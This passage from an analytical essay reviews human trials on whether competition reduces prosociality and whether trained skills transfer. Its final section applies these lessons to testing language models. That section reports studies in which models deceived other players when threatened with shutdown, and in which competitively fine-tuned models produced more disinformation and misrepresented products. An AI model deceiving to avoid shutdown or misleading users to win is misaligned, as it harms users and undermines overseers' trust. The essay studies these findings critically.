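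If PACE made students less helpful, the students it affected most may have ignored the second survey, which would make the reported effect too small. The direction of the bias is unknown, which is a good reason to rely more on the first survey.

#### What else the program changed

Besides making students compete for guaranteed university places, PACE gave poor students a realistic chance of going to university, held orientation classes for about two hours a month, and raised hopes that most students did not realize. Any of these could affect how students feel about other people. More opportunity might make them more trusting, in which case the competition did more harm than the estimate suggests. Disappointment might make them less trusting, so that the estimate overstates the harm from competition.

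Kosse and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. According to surveys of teachers and principals, PACE schools didn't grade differently or start grouping students by ability, and teachers didn't prepare more or concentrate on the best students. PACE also sent more students to university, so the researchers considered whether university, rather than the contest at school, explains the later result. Among students in the bottom 85 percent before the contest, the program raised the chance of admission by only about 1 percentage point, and the effect of PACE changed no more over the four years in this group than in the full sample.

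That check is reasonable, but most of the 85 percent competed and lost, so it can't separate the effect of two years of rivalry from the effect of losing. Results for winners and losers also conflicted in the short contest experiments.

The trial would have isolated the effect of competition better if some schools had guaranteed a place to every student above a fixed grade, just as some workers in the Ghanaian experiment earned the higher payment for making 40 pens. Those students would have had the same hope, the same classes and a similar reward without needing to beat anyone. Without such a group, the Chilean estimate combines the effects of hope, classes, reward and rivalry, though rivalry is the most plausible cause.

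#### People in general

The questions about people in general are the best test of whether a trait changed, because a former PACE student could reasonably stay wary of old rivals. The estimate for those questions is −0.12 SD, which is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. Answers about people in general and about former schoolmates correlated at 0.475, so the two results are only partly independent.

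Kosse and colleagues also tested whether the effect had shrunk since the end of school. Using the same three questions both times, they found a change of 0.003 SD and concluded that the effect is stable. But the margin of error on that change is about 0.14 SD in each direction, wide enough that the original 0.12 SD effect could have disappeared or doubled, so this test can't establish that the effect is stable. The better evidence for persistence is that PACE students still scored lower on the larger set of questions.

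The trial is fairly good evidence that two years of competition slightly lowers self-described prosociality, and weaker evidence that the drop lasts four years. It is uncertain whether the drop extends to strangers. The results could reflect a lasting change in character, or a lasting change in how people describe themselves and what they expect of others. Kosse and colleagues cite research in which preschool, a mentoring program or a mixed school made children lastingly more prosocial. This makes a change in character more believable, because if good surroundings can make people more prosocial, bad ones might make them less so.

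### Two months of a violent game

Studies of gamers can't observe people before they start playing. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (2018) by recruiting 90 adults in Germany who had played little or nothing in the previous six months. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The first group played *Grand Theft Auto V*, which rewards players for violence, for at least half an hour a day over eight weeks. The second played *The Sims 3*, in which players look after a household of virtual people. The third got no game.

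The *Sims* players are an *active control*, a comparison group that does an equally engaging activity without the ingredient under test. Like the *Grand Theft Auto* players, they have the novelty of a new console and spend hours playing, so any difference between the two groups should come from the content of the game. The group without a game shows how results change when people only retake the tests.

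On average, the *Grand Theft Auto* group played for 35 hours and the *Sims* group for 32. Everyone took the tests before the two months of play, just after, and again two months later. The researchers scheduled the second round at least a day after the last session so that any effect lasting only minutes would be gone.

The tests produced 52 scores for aggression, empathy, impulsiveness, mood and mental control. Kühn and colleagues compared the *Grand Theft Auto* players with the two other groups at both later times, which makes 52 × 2 × 2 = 208 comparisons. If the game had no effect, about ten of these would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Eight were significant, and only three pointed toward harm. None remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

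One of the eight shows why a trial needs more than one comparison group. On a word-completion test like the one in the *Halo* experiment, the *Grand Theft Auto* players' score for aggressive words rose from 0.11 to 0.19 and stayed there two months later. The score of people who played nothing changed almost identically, from 0.12 to 0.19 and then 0.18. The *Sims* players' score only went from 0.15 to 0.17 and then 0.16, so if they had been the only comparison group, the violent game would have seemed to do lasting harm. The *Grand Theft Auto* players had also started lower than the *Sims* players by chance, which left more room for their score to rise.

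The trial is good evidence against a large effect. Kühn and colleagues call it "strong evidence" against the harms that people fear, which goes too far. They calculated that their design could detect an effect corresponding to a correlation of 0.16, slightly below the average of earlier short experiments. That calculation appears to mix up two scales. With 25 *Grand Theft Auto* players, 24 *Sims* players and the reported correlation of 0.68 between a person's scores over time, the standard error of the difference in change is

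√(2 × (1 − 0.68)) × √(1/25 + 1/24) ≈ 0.23 SD.

This trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.64 SD in a single comparison. The average effect in the earlier experiments corresponds to about 0.37 SD, which this trial would have detected roughly one time in three. It would have missed an effect the size of the Chilean one more than nine times in ten.

The reported *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect," lead to the same conclusion. On average, the data were between 1.2 and 2.8 times as likely if the game had no effect as if it had some effect. Researchers usually call such evidence moderate only when the ratio is at least 3.

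The trial has further gaps as evidence about prosocial behavior. Kühn and colleagues used the term for questionnaires on empathy and social skills and for a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, so nobody had to give up money or time for another person. *Grand Theft Auto V* is mainly a story about three criminals, so its players practiced virtual violence rather than defeating other people. The participants were adults with an average age of 28, while the concern is usually about children, as the researchers acknowledge.

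In an online trial by Williams and Skoric (2005), people aged 14 to 68 played a violent game for four weeks and became no more aggressive than people who didn't play. In a trial by Teng and colleagues (2011), people who played an earlier *Grand Theft Auto* game for 12 hours over three weeks had slightly more favorable attitudes to violence afterward, but the researchers didn't measure those attitudes beforehand. Playing violent games for weeks probably doesn't change adults much, if at all.

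### Teammates and opponents

In competitive sport, unlike in an exam ranking, every player has teammates as well as rivals. Two field trials used this to test whether sport can reduce hostility between groups.

In *Types of Contact* (2021), the economist Matt Lowe randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket teams or a control group. According to VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, men with teammates from other castes made more friends and traded more efficiently across caste lines. Playing against men from other castes had the opposite effect on both.

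Among the long trials, the cricket trial is the clearest evidence that rivalry can damage relations while cooperation improves them, but its question is narrower than the Chilean trial's. Every player cooperates with teammates and competes with opponents, so the trial compares two kinds of contact with other castes rather than competition with no competition. It shows that men can come to think less well of a group after facing its members as opponents, but not that they became less kind to their families, their neighbors or strangers from their own caste.

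A trial in northern Iraq measured more carefully how far such effects reach. In 2014 the armed group Islamic State captured Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians from the area. Many believed their Muslim neighbors had helped the attackers. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams for two-month soccer leagues and randomly assigned each team three extra players, either all Muslim or all Christian. The Muslim players had also fled Islamic State, and they made up about a quarter of each mixed team.

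Mousa then compared Christians on mixed teams with Christians on all-Christian teams. Some measures concerned soccer, and others concerned Muslims the players had never met.

| Behavior | Difference on mixed teams |
|---|---|
| Would join a mixed team next season | +13 percentage points |
| Voted for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 points |
| Trained with Muslims at least weekly six months later | +49 points |
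| Came to a mixed dinner and dance | No detectable change |
| Used a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable change |
| Gave $1 to a neutral charity rather than a Christian one | No detectable change |

The 49-point result is the least surprising, because it would appear if mixed teams simply kept training together. Mousa points out that 15 percent of the mixed teams recruited more Muslims, but that is only about three teams. The sportsmanship vote is better evidence, because players had to choose someone who wasn't a teammate. So tolerance extended beyond the team to the league, but not detectably to the city.

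Mousa suggests that effort and risk are part of the reason, since a vote takes a second, while eating in Mosul meant a 40-minute drive to a city that many players had reason to fear. This would explain the unused vouchers, but players could redirect $1 without traveling, and that choice didn't change either. War may also make people especially reluctant to generalize from a few good teammates to a whole population. In an unplanned analysis, players on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant of strangers. That could mean that an unusually good experience carries over, or it could be chance in a small subgroup.

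The players' opinions changed less than their behavior on the field, with one exception. Players on mixed teams were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbors and no less likely to blame Muslims for Christians' suffering. But they scored 0.43 SD higher on an index of national unity, mainly because they agreed more that dividing Iraqis by religion and ethnicity is arbitrary.

This exception matters for the Chilean trial. The national unity index consists of broad statements about how people should see one another, and it changed a great deal while choices about strangers that required some sacrifice stayed the same. If Mousa had relied on that index alone, the trial would have seemed to change the players' general outlook. The Chilean students also answered broad questions, and nobody observed their behavior. But questionnaires don't always exaggerate change, since most of the Iraqi survey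 answers about actual groups stayed the same.

The Iraqi trial also bears on rivalry, because its all-Christian teams played against mixed teams. Players on the all-Christian teams didn't become more prejudiced over the season, and referees gave no more yellow and red cards in those matches than in others. These results seem to conflict with the Indian trial's, but that may be because the Iraqi matches were hardly contests between two communities. A Christian team facing a mixed one had at most three Muslim opponents, and the rest were Christians.

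A later field experiment in India by Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis (2024) suggests that limited carryover isn't unique to postwar Iraq. VoxDev reports that meeting many people from another group corrected wrong beliefs about that group, while sustained contact with one person built personal and economic ties. Neither kind of contact carried over fully to the wider group.

### Why the four trials differ

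| | Chile | Berlin | India | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people practiced | Outranking schoolmates | Violent play | Cricket with or against other castes | Soccer with Muslims |
| Length | Two years | Two months, about 35 hours | A cricket league | A two-month league |
| How researchers measured the effect | Questionnaires | Questionnaires and computer tests | Friendships and trade | Real choices and questionnaires |
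| Effect on relations with people involved | Slightly worse | Not measured | Better with teammates, worse with opponents | Better |
| Effect beyond them | Slightly worse, but uncertain | None detected | Not the focus of the trial | Little or none |

The Chilean and Berlin results conflict less than they seem to. The Chilean students competed for two school years over something that could decide their careers, while the Berlin players spent 35 hours on a game with nothing at stake. The Berlin trial would also almost certainly have missed a harm the size of the one found in Chile. Its result is still evidence against the larger effects reported in the short video game experiments.

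The results from Chile and Iraq are harder to reconcile. Two years of rivalry seem to have made students a little less prosocial toward everyone, while two months of teamwork made players more tolerant mainly of people in the league. Perhaps bad experiences with people generalize more readily than good ones. Mousa notes that negative contact has a disproportionate influence on prejudice. The longer exposure in Chile could also explain the difference, as could the students' age, since people may change more easily at 17. The difference may also come from the measures. If the Chilean students changed their opinions but not their habits, that trial would look much like the Iraqi one.

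The two recent studies that followed economics students have the same problem, since only the one that relied on a questionnaire found a fall.

Paying the former Chilean students to play a dictator game with a stranger would have helped settle the matter, but only with a much larger sample. If the true effect is 0.12 SD and half the variation in a single choice is noise, the measured effect would be about 0.085 SD. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the study would need about 4,400 students, more than four times as many as answered the follow-up.

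## Trials of whether trained skills transfer to other tasks

Whether two years of rivalry at school change how someone treats strangers depends on how far the effects of practice reach. Psychologists have asked the same question about skills for more than a century, and they have run many more trials on it. They call a gain on tasks much like the trained one *near transfer*, and a gain on tasks that share little with it *far transfer*. Gobet and Sala give an example in *Cognitive training*: studying algebra to get better at geometry aims at near transfer, and studying it to get better at Chinese aims at far transfer.

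### Shared elements

Schools around 1900 claimed to train general powers such as attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* by having people practice marking words on printed pages. Five people marked every word containing both *e* and *s* until they had improved considerably. Before and after this practice, they took tests that involved marking words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A among random capitals. Only part of the improvement carried over to these tests. In a similar experiment, one participant practiced marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, which cut their time by 30 percent and halved their errors. When the same person marked other parts of speech, their time fell only from 43 minutes to 41, and their errors rose from 15 to 50.

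Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between. They were 5 to 14 percent faster the second time but missed more words. Some of the trained group's gain in speed therefore came from having seen the tests before.

Thorndike and Woodworth attributed the gains that did carry over to elements the two tasks shared. People who practiced with *e* and *s* improved most in accuracy when they looked for *s* and *p*, or *e* and *r*, on pages of the same style, because they already knew how to spot one of the letters. On this theory, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

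The shared element can also be a general habit. In a companion experiment, people practiced estimating the areas of rectangles. One participant learned to correct for a tendency to guess too low, which also helped with other shapes.

### How far is far?

A century of experiments didn't settle whether far transfer happens. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that this is because researchers meant different things by "far," and describes nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the training.

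Three of the dimensions concern what a person learns. For example, a student may learn in a statistics class to distrust averages from small samples. The *learned skill* may be a fixed procedure, such as calculating a margin of error, or a general principle, such as "small samples mislead." The *performance change* may be that she works faster, makes fewer mistakes or approaches problems differently. The *memory demands* are low if someone tells her to use the rule and high if she has to remember it and notice that it applies.

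The other six concern the setting.

| Dimension | Nearer to the statistics class | Farther from it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | A question about opinion polls | A question about ancient history |
| Physical context | The same classroom | Her kitchen |
| Temporal context | The same afternoon | Ten years later |
| Functional context | An exam | Choosing a restaurant for fun |
| Social context | Working alone, as in class | Arguing with friends |
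| Modality | A written problem | A remark in a conversation |

*A Special Issue Introduction*, a 2026 overview of research on learning, explains that far transfer is harder because the learner has to extract a principle from one setting and recognize that it matters in another. Barnett and Ceci expected transfer to be most likely when people learn a general principle and apply it to a specific task, when the two tasks make similar demands, and when the new task requires little remembering. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* describes a program that met these conditions. Older adults practiced connecting names with faces and learned how memory and attention work. Afterward they were better at remembering people's occupations, which they had not practiced.

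By this standard, most of the short contest experiments tested for spillovers in settings similar to the contest, in the same session and often with another choice about money.

### Chess, music and memory training

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than people who don't play. Playing chess could cause this difference, but clever people may also be more likely to take up chess and stick with it. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments that gave children and young adolescents chess lessons, music lessons or training in *working memory*, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. The experiments tested abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and reading.

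At first sight all three kinds of training worked. Children who received them gained more than the comparison groups, by 0.34 SD for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. But the gains depended on what the comparison group did:

| Far transfer from | Compared with untreated or passive groups | Compared with active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Working memory training | 0.18 SD | 0.05 SD |

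Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10 SD.

Comparing trained children with an untreated group can make a skill seem to transfer when it doesn't. Suppose some children take weekly chess lessons, and all the children take a reasoning test in September and again in December, with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points. Every child gains 3 points from having seen such a test before. Children who spend an hour a week with an enthusiastic teacher gain 2 more, whatever the lesson is about, because they feel noticed and try harder. Chess itself adds nothing. The chess group then gains 5 points and the untreated group 3, so chess seems to raise reasoning by 2 points, or 0.2 SD. A third group, the active control, takes drawing lessons and also gains 5 points, so comparing the chess group with this one shows no effect of chess.

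Working memory training improved performance on memory tasks by 0.46 SD relative to passive control groups and 0.44 SD relative to active ones, so very little of the gain came from participants' enthusiasm.

### A meta-analysis of meta-analyses

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) covers more kinds of training and people. It is a *second-order meta-analysis*, which treats the average from each meta-analysis as one data point and estimates how much the averages differ beyond chance. It includes 1,555 effects from 332 samples with 21,968 participants. Besides chess, music and working memory, the training included video games and *exergames*, which combine mental tasks with physical exercise. Near transfer here means gains on memory tasks after working memory training, and far transfer means gains on other cognitive or academic tests after any of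 the programs.

| Studies included | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All, uncorrected | 0.30 SD | 0.12 SD |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Only those with active controls, uncorrected | 0.24 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Only those with active controls, corrected | 0.19 SD | 0.00 SD |

Near transfer remains after both corrections and was largest among typically developing children, but far transfer disappears in every group. Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of far transfer is a constant of human cognition.

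The exact zero owes something to their method. Their main correction fits a line through the studies,

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error,

and takes b₀ as the answer, because it is the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. When b₀ was not convincingly positive, they generally took whichever available estimate was closest to zero. For action video games, for example, the line gave −0.42, a variant of it gave −0.11 and a third method gave values between −0.03 and 0.03, so they used −0.01. They also assumed that training could not truly make people worse.

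The conclusion doesn't depend on these choices. When Sala and colleagues combined all the studies with active controls in an ordinary meta-analysis, without correcting for publication bias, the average far-transfer effect was 0.03 SD, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.07. This range rules out an average effect as large as the 0.12 SD drop in prosociality in Chile. The true effects also varied little between studies, with an SD of about 0.05, compared with 0.17 in the 45 experiments on competition and moral behavior.

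These analyses include only effects measured immediately after training, so they can't show what happens months later. The outcomes are all tests of thinking or schoolwork, and none measures whether people share, help or cooperate.

### Objections and a later review

In 2019, 48 researchers in the field, led by Green, argued that a verdict on "cognitive training" as a whole is misleading because programs differ and will each have their own pattern of effects. Barnett and Ceci had similarly called a single effect size for far transfer "misguided."

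Gobet and Sala reply in their later review that this is a hypothesis and that the data contradict it. They borrow a demonstration from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, which simulated 30 studies with about 40 people each. The true correlation was 0.33 in every study, but the observed correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 11 of the 30 were not significant. A reader could easily have invented reasons why some studies found a significant correlation and others didn't. If chance explains all the variation between training studies, differences between programs explain none of it.

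The answer holds for the programs and tests the studies covered. It applies less clearly to Barnett and Ceci's other dimensions of transfer, because tests taken right after training can't show how transfer changes over time.

Au and colleagues (2020) questioned whether active controls matter, since their own analysis found little difference between active and passive groups. Gobet and Sala reply that the analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer, although enthusiasm mainly affects far transfer. They also argue that not every alternative activity counts as an active control. A laboratory in Padua found medium to large gains from one kind of memory training in older adults, but its comparison groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which gave them little reason to expect an improvement. When other researchers compared the same training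 with a demanding visual search task, they found no far transfer. Gobet and Sala concede that the problem isn't universal, since they found no sign of placebo effects in video game training.

#### The case of music

The most specific challenge, which concerns music, comes from Bigand and Tillmann (2021). Their paper, *Near and far transfer*, reanalyzed the data from a 2020 meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, which covered 54 studies and estimated the effect of music lessons at 0.18 SD overall and 0.06 SD against active controls. They noticed that some of the active control groups had practiced what the test measured. In 18 of the comparisons, for instance, the control children were trained in the sounds of language and then tested on them, so music lessons had to produce far transfer to match the control group's near transfer.

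Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, then studies without a test before the lessons, and then a few extreme results. The average rose to 0.23 SD (margin of error 0.14 to 0.33), and they concluded that music lessons produce some far transfer.

Bigand and Tillmann are right that the comparisons with language training were unfair. Gobet and Sala themselves hold that a control activity should lack only the ingredient being tested, and language training adds an ingredient of its own. But Bigand and Tillmann's new average doesn't meet that standard either, because it still includes many studies with untreated control groups. They kept those studies because the type of control group no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.16). With so few studies, the difference could easily miss significance even if enthusiasm accounted for much of the effect. Music training may have a small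 benefit, but confirming it would take new trials with fair control groups.

The usual explanation for such a benefit is also hard to defend. *Formal String Instrument Training in a Class Setting*, which reports far transfer in primary school children, suggests that playing an instrument strengthens working memory, attention and processing speed, which then improves reasoning. If so, training working memory directly should improve reasoning at least as well, but it does not.

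### Twenty years after ten lessons

The largest trial in the field, ACTIVE, tested transfer over a much longer time. Between 1998 and 1999, it recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 or older and randomly assigned them to memory training, reasoning training, speed training or no contact. Speed training consisted of finding objects on a computer screen in ever shorter times. Each kind of training took up to ten sessions of about an hour over five or six weeks. Some people had booster sessions after 11 and 35 months.

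Gross, Rebok and Boot acknowledge in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (2019) that cognitive training usually fails to improve untrained abilities or everyday life. However, *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports that after ten years, the group given speed training had a 29 percent lower risk of dementia than the untreated group, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

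In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed 2,021 of the participants through records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Doctors diagnosed dementia in 49 percent of the untreated group. The table gives *hazard ratios*, the rate of new diagnoses in each trained group divided by the rate in the untreated group, so a ratio of 0.75 means a rate 25 percent lower.

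| Training | Everyone assigned to it | With boosters | Without boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |
| Memory | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.07) | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.06) |
| Reasoning | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.83 (0.66 to 1.04) | 0.96 (0.76 to 1.21) |

NIH, which funded the trial, highlights the 25 percent reduction in its announcement, *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026). That figure applies only to the 264 people who got speed training and were assigned to boosters. When everyone assigned to each kind of training is counted, none of the three kinds significantly lowered the risk.

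Selection may have made the booster group's results look better. Only people who had finished at least eight of the ten sessions could get boosters, and these people were healthier to begin with, or at least did better later. Among all trained participants, 43 percent of those who finished received a diagnosis, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't. The untreated group, by contrast, includes people who would have dropped out of training. It is fairer to compare speed trainees randomly assigned to boosters with those who finished the sessions but didn't get boosters. The ratio for that comparison is 0.81, with a margin of error from 0.66 to 1.00, which at most suggests that boosters helped.

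The untreated group had no contact with the researchers, so comparing the speed group with it can't rule out effects of company or encouragement. But the memory and reasoning groups met as often as the speed group, so they can serve as active controls. Among everyone assigned to training, their results were practically the same as the speed group's. Coe and colleagues report that one of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed training, and that the published study plan accidentally left out the boosters.

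So ACTIVE doesn't overturn the finding that far transfer is rare, but it is a reason not to treat tests taken right after training as conclusive. Its use of insurance records is also worth copying. In Chile, four out of five students were missing from the second survey, while Coe and colleagues matched 2,763 of the 2,802 original participants to Medicare records, though they later excluded a quarter of those matched because their claims were incomplete.

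### From skills to dispositions

Even if chess doesn't make children better at mathematics, competing could still make them less prosocial, because what people learn from competing may be very different from what they learn from chess.

An expectation such as "people will take advantage of you if they can" isn't tied to a particular task, unlike a strong chess player's knowledge of tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which is useless away from the board. The expectation could affect how someone behaves in a salary negotiation, a shared kitchen or a prisoner's dilemma. So could a norm such as "everyone looks after himself" or a habit of checking who is ahead. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the shared element would be other people with interests of their own, who are present in nearly every social situation. Under their theory, competition could therefore have wide effects, much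 as the habit of correcting low guesses helped with every shape. Barnett and Ceci's conditions also favor transfer here, since an expectation about people is a general principle that takes little effort to remember.

Training a skill also differs from training a disposition because it has to teach people something they can't yet do, such as fractions. Almost everyone already knows how to share €10, so training that changes how much they share only has to make one familiar choice more likely than another. This may be why a short lesson in self-interest reduced gifts within the hour, while weeks of memory practice did not improve reasoning. Changes in disposition may also be quicker to undo.

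Expectations about other people, like skills, can be specific to the setting where they were learned. A person may learn to distrust colleagues in a sales contest without becoming less trusting of neighbors. The Christian soccer players in Iraq became more tolerant of Muslims in their league, but there was no detectable change in their tolerance of Muslims in the nearby city. Economics students expected little of others in a game about money, but a different group of economics students expected about as much of a stranger who found a wallet as other students did.

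The skill trials are evidence against one version of the worry, that competing strengthens a general competitive drive the way lifting weights builds a muscle. Working memory is about the best candidate for a faculty that could be strengthened this way, since so many tasks use it, but training it improved little except performance on memory tasks. Anyone who thinks competition strengthens a general faculty has to explain why that faculty would be different. The trials are largely irrelevant to the version in which competition changes beliefs or norms.

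Two assumptions in the skill research also don't carry over to competition. Sala and colleagues could reasonably assume that memory training harms nobody's reasoning, but a study of competition can't rule out harm in advance, because harm is the hypothesis being tested. Gobet and Sala argue that if the average effect is zero, training can't help some people, since it would then have to harm others. Competition could plausibly do both, for example by making losers resentful and winners generous, or the reverse, and its average effect could still be zero.

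A trial could separate these accounts by testing the same people in situations increasingly removed from the contest, such as with former rivals, with strangers in a money game, and with a neighbor who needs help. If spillovers depend on shared content, they should shrink at each step. If competition changes what people expect of others in general, it should also affect how they treat the neighbor, at least when helping him depends on trusting him. Existing results are mixed, since the effect faded with distance from the contest in Iraq but apparently not in Chile.

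## What the human studies imply for tests of language models

Researchers and developers train language models on tasks with winners, such as games, negotiations and sales pitches that compete for customers. A model rewarded for winning might become less cooperative or less honest in ordinary use, for example when a shopper asks it about a faulty product. This training usually uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and a rule or a judge scores each attempt. The process then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

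The claim has the same form as the one about people, and researchers can go wrong in the same ways when they test it.

### Finished models and their earlier versions

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 finished models from seven developers play 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating with a partner, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did.

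The low rates can't safely be blamed on rewards for winning, because the 25 models also differ in size, in the text they learned from and in every later stage of training, and outsiders know little about most of this. Comparisons of economics students with arts students have the same problem. Trends over time don't help much either. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Both companies presumably used more reinforcement learning over time, so that alone can't explain trends in opposite directions.

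Comparing a model with its own earlier versions removes this problem, much as testing the same students twice does. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model families, each with three released *checkpoints*, or copies saved at different stages of training. The first checkpoint had been trained only to predict text, the second also to imitate example answers, and the third also on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas.

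In one dilemma, players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit the two other players. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the text predictors did this about 54 percent of the time, the imitators 14 percent and the final models 10 percent. Nearly all of the fall came from imitating examples, before the developers had used any rewards. A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints might well have attributed the fall to the rewards.

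However, the text predictors paid just as often when the benefit to others fell by about half, so many of them may have been choosing almost at random, and the 54 percent may not reflect much goodwill. If so, the imitation stage taught the models to understand the game, and a lower rate doesn't mean they became less prosocial.

A before-and-after comparison also can't show which part of the training caused a change. Researchers compared economics students with students of other subjects. With a model, a researcher can do better by making two copies of one checkpoint and training them identically except for the part being tested.

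### Games a model may recognize

Economics students sometimes treat a question about people as an exercise with a right answer. Language models may likewise recognize the prisoner's dilemma as an exercise, because they have read many textbook discussions of it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested this with four open-weight models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with instructions to maximize its own payoff. The researchers then disguised the game step by step. The table gives cooperation rates, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

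| Version of the game | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Described as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different payoffs, same incentives | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves called Circle and Square instead of Cooperate and Defect | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when one of the moves was called "Cooperate." In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time. The smallest model defected in the named game, apparently because it recognized the name, and cooperated far more often when the name was removed.

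A test that uses the familiar labels can therefore mislead in two ways. Training might weaken a model's reaction to the word "cooperate" without changing how it treats others, which would look like a loss of prosocial behavior. It might also leave that reaction intact while making the model more ruthless wherever the word doesn't appear, which the test would miss.

A model that cooperates about half the time in a disguised game may simply be confused. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 random games and checked how close the play came to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone. Llama 70B did not come close in any of them. This is one reason to use many different tests, including ordinary tasks that are not games. The 45 experiments on competition and moral behavior are another, because their results depended heavily on the design.

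### Answers, actions and repeated play

In the Iraqi soccer trial, the players' views on national unity changed a lot, but their choices about strangers hardly changed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, expect a similar gap in *agents*, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by sending email or running code. A typical questionnaire item describes a babysitter and asks the model to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal. The model gives up nothing by answering correctly, and a right answer mainly shows that it knows what people approve of. An agent at work receives a stream of messages and files, has to notice for itself that something is wrong, and can respond in many ways.

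The argument is plausible, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. Questionnaire answers might predict some agents' actions well enough.

There is better evidence that a model's answers can shift without any lasting change in the model. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) asked four models thousands of yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, before and after five rounds of a social dilemma with two other players. The models received no training in between. When all three players had the same neutral instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, rose by 14 points out of 100, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell by 9. After the game, gpt-oss-120b scored higher on four of six prosocial traits.

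The models answered with the whole game still in their context, including an instruction that began "You are a competitive game player." A new conversation would return each model to its starting state. The shifts therefore resemble the short-lived reactions of people who have just left a contest, and a researcher who wants to measure the effect of training should ask each question in a new conversation.

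Merely presenting a task as a contest may have no effect. In *Lying to Win* (2026), none of the three models tested deceived anyone in a game when the stakes were only winning or losing. When the instructions threatened the model with shutdown, Qwen-3-235B deceived in 42 percent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27 percent, while GPT-4o still never did. These reactions to a threat don't show how months of rewards for winning would affect a model's behavior.

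Models can also behave differently in a single decision than in repeated play. In a public goods game played once, the final models in the study by Liu and colleagues contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the imitators. Over 200 rounds, they contributed 0.8 points less often. In another game, one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone, so each player would prefer that someone else volunteer. The final models volunteered 2.7 points more often than the imitators in a single decision and 7.3 points less often in repeated play. In all seven families, their rate of volunteering relative to the imitators was lower in repeated play than in a single decision. The pattern was weaker or absent in other games, and in the repeated public goods game the families differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

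The round a researcher examines can matter just as much. In the ten-round games that Affonso ran, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth. In the tenth round, when no partner could retaliate, it never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 still did so 57 percent of the time. Both models would look cooperative in a test that measured only the first round.

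### Harm inside the trained task

The best-known evidence that competition corrupts language models comes from sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write two versions of each message. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another model, chose the version it preferred. El and Zou then *fine-tuned* the small models, training them further on the winning versions, and tested them on products, candidates and news stories not used in the training.

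In nine of ten comparisons, the trained models produced more harmful content. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for one model, Qwen, a relative increase of 188.6 percent. For the other model, Llama, it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. After one kind of training, Qwen's sales pitches also misrepresented products more often (1.4 percent of the time, up from 0.9), although they won hardly any more customers.

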